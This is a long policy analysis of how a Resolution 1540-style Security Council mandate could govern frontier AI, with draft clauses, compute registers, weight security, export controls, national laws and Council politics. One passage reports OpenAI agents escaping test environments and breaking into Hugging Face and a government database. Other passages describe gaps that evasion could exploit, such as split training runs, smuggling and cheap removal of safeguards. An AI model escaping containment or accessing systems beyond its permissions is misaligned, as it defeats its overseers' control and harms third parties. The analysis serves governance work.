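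Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Running at full speed, they could carry out 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years for 10²⁴. A hobbyist probably wouldn't own that many, but a university laboratory might. The threshold is this low because Scher and colleagues think that one mistake could be fatal and that nobody knows how much training is too much. A government that considered extinction very unlikely would probably find the threshold too strict.

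To keep the definitions current, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. At first only the United States and China sit on that council, and each has a veto.

An alternative version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits but a council of 15, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and no vetoes. A training run between the two main limits may go ahead if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, whereas Scher and colleagues require written approval from both countries' inspectors. The same definition would therefore allow rather different amounts of research, depending on who applied it.

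Both drafts are treaties, modelled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would bind only the states that joined. A Council mandate could use their definitions without adopting their near-total ban on new frontier models. But the thresholds would then need rethinking, because Scher and colleagues chose them to stop the industry rather than license it.

### Proposals that start from Resolution 1540

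Very few published proposals use Resolution 1540 as a model for controlling AI developers. The clearest examples of work on the resolution and AI, by Punzi and by Nicolini, are mainly about weapons. Nicolini also describes this literature as limited. Wasil and colleagues studied five international security arrangements for lessons about AI, but Resolution 1540 was not one of them.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, but excluded those that argue for extending existing agreements to particular AI applications. Her review shows how much attention researchers have given to other nuclear models, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not how often people have proposed such extensions.

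The neglect of Resolution 1540 is odd, because some proposals need what it offers. *Superintelligence Strategy* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with uniting governments to keep nuclear material from terrorists. But that treaty did little about private actors, which is partly why the Council adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution is a closer precedent for requiring governments to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors".

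### A narrow clause and a broad one

A narrow mandate would deal only with AI as a route to the weapons that Resolution 1540 already covers. It could combine intended use with tested capabilities:

> The Security Council decides that all States shall adopt and enforce laws that:
>
> (a) forbid any person or entity to train, alter or supply an AI model knowing that it will help a non-State actor to make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon; and
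>
> (b) control the release and transfer of any AI model that, in tests meeting the Committee's current standard, gives substantial help in making such a weapon beyond what public sources offer.
>
> A licence does not exempt its holder from these laws. Paragraph (b) does not apply to models that a State's armed forces keep for their own use.

Here "non-State actor" means the person who wants the weapon, so the term can keep its old meaning. The licensed company and the start-up would have the same duties. The programmer would commit an offence by knowingly helping a terrorist, and would need permission to publish an altered model that failed the test. Altering the model privately out of curiosity would remain legal. The clause would not cover a company that lost control of a system containing no specialist information about weapons.

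A broad mandate would cover that danger too, and would need a list of activities:

> The Security Council decides that no State shall carry out, or allow any person or entity within its jurisdiction to carry out, any of the following without a licence that meets the minimum standards in the Annex:
>
> (a) training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training by the same developer;
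>
> (b) training a model of any size that reaches a capability level listed in the Annex, publishing its weights, or removing its safeguards; or
>
> (c) using AI systems to design or train such models without human supervision.
>
> This applies to States' own programmes, including military ones. The limit in (a) falls by two-thirds each year unless the Committee decides otherwise.

With this wording, a permissive state could not comply by licensing everyone, because a licence below the minimum standards would not count. The start-up would have to get a licence that met those standards or stop. The programmer would need one to remove the safeguards from a dangerous model, but not to make harmless changes to it.

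The yearly reduction is based on an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year. If the Committee decided by consensus, one member could block a freeze on the limit but could not stop the yearly reduction. The drawback is that the clause would cover more developers every year, including some with harmless models, unless all fifteen members agreed to end the reduction.

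## What controls states would have to write into law

Each parliament would have to write rules that officials could apply to a particular data centre or file, whether the Council's mandate was narrow or broad. An international agreement could also place duties directly on AI companies, as *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) notes, but this is uncommon, and states would probably still have to enforce those duties.

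The controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 offer a starting point. According to UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), they help secure an item from production to end user so that nobody can divert it. An AI model has a similar path, in which a factory makes chips, a developer uses them to produce weights, and a company sells access to the model or publishes it.

### Registers of chips and training runs

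Paragraph 3(a) requires states to account for sensitive items. In AI, chips are the easiest item to count. A law could require the owner of any large cluster to register its location, operator and number of chips, and to report any sale or move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register and a record of each chip's movements from the factory to the user.

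Officials could start with deliveries from TSMC, because the Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's own chips would need separate records, but they are still a small part of the total. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

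A second register would list training runs. Developers would declare the site, the dates and the planned amount of computation before they started, and the actual amount afterwards. A regulator could check these figures against the chip register. For example, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company with such a cluster declared only a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in those 90 days, the regulator would ask what else it had used the chips for.

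A company with many registered chips might not be training a frontier model, since the same chips can also run finished models for customers. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, so most chips on a register would probably never train a frontier model. A developer could also divide a training run among several sites that are each too small to register. Registers would not help much with models whose weights are already public, because altering them takes so few chips.

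### Security for model weights

The physical protection that paragraph 3(b) requires would become security for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive. Someone with access could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the law limited outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

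A law could also require background checks on staff, approval by two people for any transfer, and regular break-in attempts by outside testers. The regulator would then see audit reports, access records and the testers' results, but it might not detect a theft. An inventory would reveal that a canister of nerve agent had been stolen, but not that a file had been copied, because the original would still be there.

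Companies often keep copies of their models in several countries to serve customers quickly. A model trained in a country with strict rules could therefore have a copy in a poorly guarded data centre abroad. Either every country that hosts a copy would need the same standard, or the developer's home country would have to forbid the developer from sending copies to countries without that standard.

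Security rules can stop an employee or a hacker from publishing an open-weight model before anyone has tested it. Once the developer releases the model, its weights are public, so protecting the developer's own copy achieves nothing.

### Exports of chips, weights and remote access

Paragraphs 3(c) and 3(d) deal with borders and trade. Customs officers can inspect and seize chips, and the United States already requires licences to export the most advanced ones to China. The licence conditions can be unrelated to safety. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters of Nvidia's H200 chip must show that sales to China will not reduce the supply for American customers. An AI mandate would need conditions on the buyer's intended use and how well it protects its models.

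Smugglers evade even well-funded controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

The short-lived American chip rule of January 2025 would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, since anyone abroad could already download them. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because weights do not pass through customs. Officials would see the licence applications that companies chose to submit, but would have trouble spotting an unlicensed transfer among the other encrypted traffic leaving a data centre.

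A customer can also rent chips in another country over the internet without moving chips or weights. Epoch AI notes that American controls generally allow Chinese customers to do this. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill to restrict it, by 369 votes to 22, according to siliconeposh's *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars*, an online guide to the chip trade. Resolution 1540 covers services connected with an export, such as financing and transport, but renting out a machine that stays where it is is not such a service, so the Council would have to mention remote access expressly.

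### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers would be responsible for checking the final users of the computing power they rent out. They would verify each customer's identity and real owner, ask about the purpose of any large order, and tell the regulator about orders big enough to train a dangerous model.

A few companies could do much of this work. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The rule was still not in force in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

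A cloud provider would know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and could often guess from the network traffic whether the customer was training a model. It would not normally know what the model was learning, and many customers would refuse to let it check. A customer could also split the work among several providers, using companies with different names. To detect this, providers would have to share records about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

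Even honest and careful providers would miss small jobs. Weakening the safeguards of a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could perform that many in roughly four hours, though the model would need several chips to fit in memory. To a provider, the job would look like a student project. A user with suitable hardware at home would not need a provider.

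### Licences and incident reports

Resolution 1540 requires export controls, which usually involve licences, but it does not require a company to get permission before making a lawful product. An AI licence would require developers to get such permission. The developer would submit its security plan, the amount of computation it planned to use and later its test results, and the regulator could approve the project, attach conditions or refuse.

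The regulator's knowledge would depend heavily on whether it could test the model itself. If it had to rely on the company's own results, it would learn only about the dangers the company had thought to look for. Licensing also gives officials power over competitors and critics of the government, so a fair system would need published criteria and a right of appeal. Withdrawing a licence works only if the company has not shared the model's weights.

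The other addition is a requirement that companies tell the regulator within days if somebody steals their model weights, a model breaks out of a test environment, or a customer gets serious help with a weapon. Baker suggests that states could also be required to warn one another when a security incident occurs or a model reaches an agreed level of capability. These warnings would matter when an AI agent run in one country breaks into a computer in another, since a report to the company's own regulator does not by itself warn the victim.

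A company can only report what it notices. A strict penalty for incidents, rather than for hiding them, might encourage it to look less carefully. The publisher of an open-weight model has no record of how people use it and may hear about an incident from the news.

### The laws in force in late 2026

The European Union, California, the US federal government and China have each adopted parts of this list.

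| Control | EU AI Act | California's frontier law | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters | No | No | No general register | No general register |
| Notice or approval | Notice when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations | Public report at release | Voluntary access before release | Assessment and filing before public launch |
| Security for weights | Required for the largest models | Large developers publish their measures | No general rule | General cybersecurity law |
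| Export controls | Not in the Act | No | Advanced chips, and some models in June 2026 | Some listed AI technologies |
| Checks on cloud customers | No | No | No general duty | Real-name rules for users |
| Incident reports | Required for the largest models | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No general duty | Serious cybersecurity incidents |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer whose model presents systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A voluntary code of practice fills in details, such as a five-day limit for reporting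 stolen weights.

The EU's AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, wherever they trained them, which gives the EU influence over American and Chinese developers. Its systemic-risk rules also apply to publishers of the largest open-weight models. The Act does not cover models that are trained elsewhere and never offered in Europe, or systems used only for military purposes.

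California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan that includes how they protect unreleased model weights. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

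The US federal government has gone furthest in practice, but with the least legislation to support it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing.

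These events show that a government can, within days, stop a leading company from offering a model, which answers one doubt about an AI mandate. This was possible only because Anthropic kept the weights on computers the company controlled. The American system would also be hard to describe in a report to the Council. Because its standard is unpublished, companies and foreign governments cannot tell what a model must do to pass, and another state could not copy the standard.

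Under China's main rules, which date from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launching a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment deals largely with the model's output, including on politics. The rules do not cover research or internal use, so they have little effect on how a company trains a model that it does not offer to the Chinese public. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but set no detailed duties for developers. In November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

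Governments have started with the companies that release models, and have done much less about the chips and cloud services those companies depend on. A mandate that included registers and customer checks would require new laws in the United States and China as well as in countries with no AI industry.

### How much two, five or ten states would cover

Laws in a few states might be enough, because so few states have the computing power. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from customs records, that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips that China made itself. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on these estimates, gives the American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 as 78 per cent.

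Compliance by these two countries alone would cover about 82 per cent of the total. It is less clear how the remaining 18 per cent is divided. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart with slightly different totals, puts the whole European Union below 5 per cent. For illustration, if the third-placed country had 3.6 per cent and each one after it had four-fifths as much as the one before, the top five would have about 91 per cent of the total and the top ten about 97 per cent.

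The part those percentages leave out is still large. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, had a capacity equal to about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but the calculation below uses a more cautious 40 million.

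Suppose also that training a model to have a certain dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the developer would need about 320,000 H100s to finish training in that time. The last two columns show how many such runs the chips outside the complying states could carry out at once, now and in three years, if the computation required falls by two-thirds each year and the number of chips stays the same.

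| States that comply | Share of computing power covered | H100-equivalents outside | Runs possible now | Runs possible in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 82% | 7.2 million | 22 | about 600 |
| Top five | about 91% | 3.7 million | 11 | about 310 |
| Top ten | about 97% | 1.2 million | 3 | about 100 |

The "now" column overstates the immediate danger. The chips outside the complying states are spread over many sites, and their owners are using them for other things. Few of those sites could train such a model alone. The United States and China also account for nearly all the computation used to train the notable models charted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Those two governments could cover almost all developers of the most advanced models today.

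The number of chips needed would fall quickly as methods improve. After three years, the same capability would need about 12,000 H100s, which a medium-sized country could buy. After six years it would need about 440, and after nine years about 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. Nobody knows whether methods will keep improving at that rate for nine years, but Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that roughly matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

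The supply of chips is also growing, by a factor of about 3.3 a year according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the states outside the system kept pace, they would have 36 times as much computing power after three years, and the figures in the last column would rise by the same factor. The ten complying states would still have 97 per cent of the computing power.

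Other estimates would change the starting point. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese government institute that gave China 39 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31 per cent, so the two would cover only 70 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's older data as minimums because China discloses little. If the shares below third place fell more slowly, with each country having nine-tenths of the capacity of the one above it, the top ten would cover 92 per cent. The United States and China hold the two largest shares in every version.

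A state also might not control all the chips on its territory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says that the owner may be a foreign company and the users may be in a third country. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) makes a similar distinction across the whole industry, reporting that companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. The United States could order American cloud companies to apply its rules in their foreign data centres, which would raise coverage above 82 per cent. The host country might object or insist on its own rules.

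### Where every state is needed

A frontier developer could try to avoid the rules by moving to another country, but a lax AI law would not be enough to attract it. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank study of 85 countries, found that the cost of producing AI computing power differs by only 12 to 20 per cent between them, because chips are the main expense and cost about the same everywhere. Moving would therefore not be ruinously expensive, but the study also found that buyers care more about stable regulation, dependable power contracts and friendly relations with their own government than about cost. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* adds that companies gain most from countries that can connect a data centre to electricity quickly.

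Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for a 5-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates, several sites of at least 1 gigawatt in Saudi Arabia and India, and a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. A system that began with two members would need to include the host countries before these sites opened.

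Universal membership matters little for the first training of a new frontier model. The United States, China, the next few host countries and the countries that make the chips could register nearly all the relevant clusters, and a country with no large data centre would have nothing to register. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

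Wide membership matters much more for controls on trade and remote access than for registers and licences, since a smuggler needs only one country that does not check and a customer can rent chips in any country with a data centre. It matters most once a model's weights are public, because somebody can download and misuse the model anywhere. Every state would then need a criminal law against using such a model to make a weapon, and police who could enforce it. Resolution 1540 already requires similar laws. The Council could therefore give all states the criminal and customs duties, and require registers and licences only in states with large clusters or developers.

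### What a state could report, and what others would have to check

A government can prove some things by reporting them. If it sends the text of its licensing law, outsiders can check whether the law covers open-weight models and what the penalties are. It can also name its regulator and report the numbers of staff, clusters, refused licences and incidents. Kazakhstan's 1540 report had almost no such figures, and a good reporting template for AI would require them.

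A government's report cannot prove that its register is complete, that a company described its training run truthfully or that the company's security would stop a capable thief. The government may even be hiding a project of its own. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on what states disclose. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, while a party to the convention, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. An opposition group also exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, but in that case the International Atomic Energy Agency could follow up with inspections.

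Outsiders can check some claims about chips without site visits. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries sometimes record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, but it is large enough to justify questions. A report based only on Malaysia's export figures would have missed it. A small staff like the 1540 Group of Experts could make such comparisons routinely.

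This method can find large discrepancies but not small ones. If a world register covered 99 per cent of 40 million H100-equivalents, it would omit 400,000, more than the 320,000 needed for the training run in the example. Somebody who managed to collect all the missing chips in one place could carry out that run using only unregistered chips.

Scher and colleagues would combine evidence from company reports, chip factory deliveries, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A frontier cluster uses so much power that it is hard to hide from anyone looking for it. But finding a cluster does not reveal what its chips are doing, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, and later tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could detect whether they were training a new model or running an old one.

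Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest going further, with chips that enforce a limit on computation or stop working unless their licence is renewed. They acknowledge that some of these devices are not ready. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's chips, which many governments would consider more dangerous than an unregistered training run.

Inspectors who examine code could learn how a company builds its models. The United States once rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it could have exposed companies' trade secrets. Inspectors could instead count chips, read power meters and compare the total computation with what the company had declared. They would learn less about the model, but a developer would still have trouble hiding a very large training run. These checks would not verify that the model's weights were secure, and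 even if a hired team of hackers failed to break in, another team might succeed.

States can also withdraw their consent. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. An AI inspectorate would likewise depend on the continued consent of the United States and China. It would also have to visit many more sites than the few dozen largest data centres, which hold only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power if Liang's figures are right.

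## Whether the Council would adopt an AI mandate

An AI mandate would need the consent of the United States and China, since either could veto the resolution. In late 2026 the American government opposed any global governance of AI. China wanted a worldwide framework but objected to limits on which AI technology a country may choose.

### Council meetings from 2023 to September 2026

The United Kingdom held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held another in December 2024. By the time South Korea convened a third in September 2025, most members agreed that misuse of AI could threaten peace, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They disagreed about whether the Council should address the issue. Some members preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia did not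 want the Council to pre-empt talks already under way in those bodies. At the 2025 meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

A Council president can usually arrange a briefing without asking members to agree on a text, which is harder even when the text is non-binding. For the 2026 anniversary of the 11 September attacks, members negotiated their first statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, partly because of the wording on new technology (Global Issues' *Ambassadors mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026)).

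France, which held the Council's presidency in September, called a meeting on AI and international security for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government database of health statistics.

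### What the scientist and the companies asked for

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them. He called for governments to license frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

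AI companies often argue that none of them can slow down while the others keep going, and a mandate would be meant to solve this Hobbesian problem. Bengio rejected the companies' argument, saying that the race was "the product of choices" and that companies that claimed they would slow down if they could were able to do so. But if the companies choose to race, a government still has to stop them, so his argument supports licensing as much as theirs does.

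Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and dangers of frontier models. He also wanted a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

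Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security. He said the risks were serious enough to involve the Security Council, not only economic or technology ministries (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026).

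The ban would be easy to support because most of it is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires all states to forbid non-state actors to develop them. A ban that mentioned AI would remove some doubt about who counts as assisting, but it would not require Anthropic or its competitors to test models or screen customers. Amodei's proposals on testing and verification would change much more, and governments would find them much harder to accept.

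Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was less worried about powerful AI itself than about only a few companies and countries having it. He suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents do, and he favoured wider use of open-source AI. His company's business depends on people being free to publish models, so it would have a good deal to lose from a mandate that required a licence to do so. The large closed developers have interests too, since they can afford licences and audits more easily than a new competitor can, and common standards would restrain their rivals as well as themselves.

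### Positions of the five permanent members

Kratsios told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also quotes him as saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

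The American government accepts some control of AI companies. Three months earlier it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But it evidently does not accept that an international body may order it to restrain American developers. A resolution modelled on 1540 would impose such an order, even though American officials would carry it out.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology and hoped for a widely accepted global framework soon. But he said each country has the right to choose its own AI technology and services, and he encouraged open-source development. Xinhua's summary of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), reports that he also objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. China might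 therefore support a UN agreement that gave developing countries more say but reject one that restricted the export or publication of Chinese models.

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative said reducing the risks meant first of all keeping AI under human control, and that each state should decide on its own controls. The representative also said that international discussion should be among governments and rest on consensus. Resolution 1540 also leaves each state to write its own laws, but it requires every state to control private weapon makers. Russia appears to want national governments to decide whether to control AI, as well as how.

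France argued that the Council should take up AI because the technology makes expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the early atomic age and urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with AI companies that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent a disaster. He wanted a single set of global standards. Although Britain is a permanent member of the Council, he planned to pursue those standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, rather than through the Council.

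### The November debate and the British plan

Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026) reports that the Council's new informal expert group on technology held its first meeting on 18 November 2026. The group cannot adopt resolutions, but it may give members some of the technical advice they have lacked. Earlier that autumn, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a formal AI body or even a new agenda item. The center therefore recommended adapting what the Council already has, for example by holding regular briefings on AI.

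On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on minimum requirements for frontier AI and on methods for checking the risks, with independent oversight. He also said that AI companies must be accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). According to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026), he wanted states to create a global safety framework within a year. The Secretary-General can propose such a framework but has no vote in the Council.

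According to Global Issues, about 100 countries tried to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but failed at talks on military AI in Geneva the week before the debate. The forum works by consensus, so even a large majority could not open negotiations on its own.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI through the G20. Under its four principles, people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check on developers, and AI should be kept from bad actors. The British government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to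 draw a line in the sand* (2026). Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

### How the interests differ from those of 2004

Resolution 1540 required very little of the permanent members. It did not restrict their own nuclear weapons, and it was aimed at terrorists and illicit dealers, whom none of the five wished to defend. The United States already had the kind of export controls it was asking other countries to adopt. The strongest objections to the Council writing laws came from countries such as India and Pakistan, which had no veto.

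An AI mandate would put the heaviest duties on companies in the United States and China. Both governments see these companies as a source of wealth and military strength, and each fears falling behind the other. The most determined opponent of global AI rules is a permanent member of the Council and could veto the mandate.

Resolution 1540 also had a strong sponsor in the United States, which spent months persuading the other permanent members. France and Britain could draft an AI mandate, but they have much less to offer Washington or Beijing for their votes. Their support among elected members also changes every year. Slovenia initiated the December 2025 joint statement on AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, and left the Council the same day. Of the four countries behind the statement, only France will still be a member in January 2027.

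The companies' own requests for rules would help the sponsors of an AI mandate. Governments usually resist international regulation partly to protect their industries, but two heads of leading American companies told the Council that they wanted common standards. They did not change the answer of the American government, which has its own reasons to resist, including rivalry with China and a general dislike of international bodies. The companies might also become less enthusiastic once a draft set out the costs.

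Russia's interests are less clear. None of the world's leading AI developers is Russian, so limits on frontier training would restrain Russia's rivals more than Russia itself. But it may fear rules that would make its weaker position permanent. It could also withhold its vote to gain something in an unrelated dispute, as happened with the committee chairs in 2026.

### Which version could avoid a veto

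Under its policy of late 2026, the United States would almost certainly veto a broad mandate that required licences for training frontier models and let the Council set minimum standards. Such a mandate would be very close to what Kratsios meant by global governance. China would probably object to any licence requirement for publishing the weights of powerful models. If the aim were to prevent loss of control, the mandate would also have to cover military programmes, and all five permanent members would then be regulating their own armed forces.

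A narrow mandate is more likely to be adopted, but Council members would react very differently to the two parts of the narrow clause drafted earlier. One part would make it a crime to supply or alter an AI model knowing that it would help a private group make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. China has called for action against terrorist misuse, and none of the five permanent members would want to be seen protecting a person who does this. The United States has also shown some interest in the subject. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system.

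The other part would require states to control the release of models that fail a weapons test meeting the 1540 Committee's standard. An international committee would then be setting a rule for American companies, and Chinese companies might have to stop publishing some of their best models. Sponsors could instead let each state choose its own test, which might win the votes but would again allow states to use easy tests.

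The version most likely to pass would therefore require states to criminalize knowing assistance, and might also ask them to test powerful models and report serious incidents. It would do little about careless companies and nothing about loss of control over AI systems. Sponsors would do better to present it as an update to non-proliferation law than as a step in governing AI, and the review of Resolution 1540 due by December 2027 would be a natural time to propose it.

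A veto can block even a modest resolution. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, saying the draft was too narrow and should ban all weapons in space. A government that disliked an AI resolution could likewise object that it was incomplete, without openly opposing its aim.

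A permanent member that disliked a narrow text but did not want to be blamed for defending terrorists could abstain and let it pass with nine other votes. The resolution would still bind that member. But if the United States abstained, the government responsible for most of the leading developers would be carrying out an order it had not supported, and nobody could easily penalise it for doing so badly.

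### What a major incident might change

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so positions can change quickly. The breaches of 2026 helped bring AI before the Council, but the American position changed little. A larger disaster might have more effect, depending on who suffered and who was to blame.

If terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the permanent members would have a common enemy, as they did in 2001. The Council would have a good chance of adopting a narrow mandate, especially if the victims were American or Chinese. A disaster caused by a company's runaway system would create more support for a broad mandate. But if an American company's system shut down hospitals in another country, the United States might prefer to discipline the company on its own, to keep control of the rules and avoid accepting responsibility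 for the harm.

The outcome would be worse if governments disagreed about the cause. After a joint investigation blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks, Russia vetoed extensions of the investigation's mandate in 2017. If governments argued in the same way over an AI system that had damaged a power grid, the Council might be unable to agree on what had happened, let alone on a law to prevent a repeat.

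A crisis also leaves little time for drafting. Members might adopt a threshold or definition that lawyers had hardly examined, and such wording can last a long time, as it has in Resolution 1540. Supporters of a mandate therefore have reason to draft a text in advance, even if the Council would not adopt it at the time.

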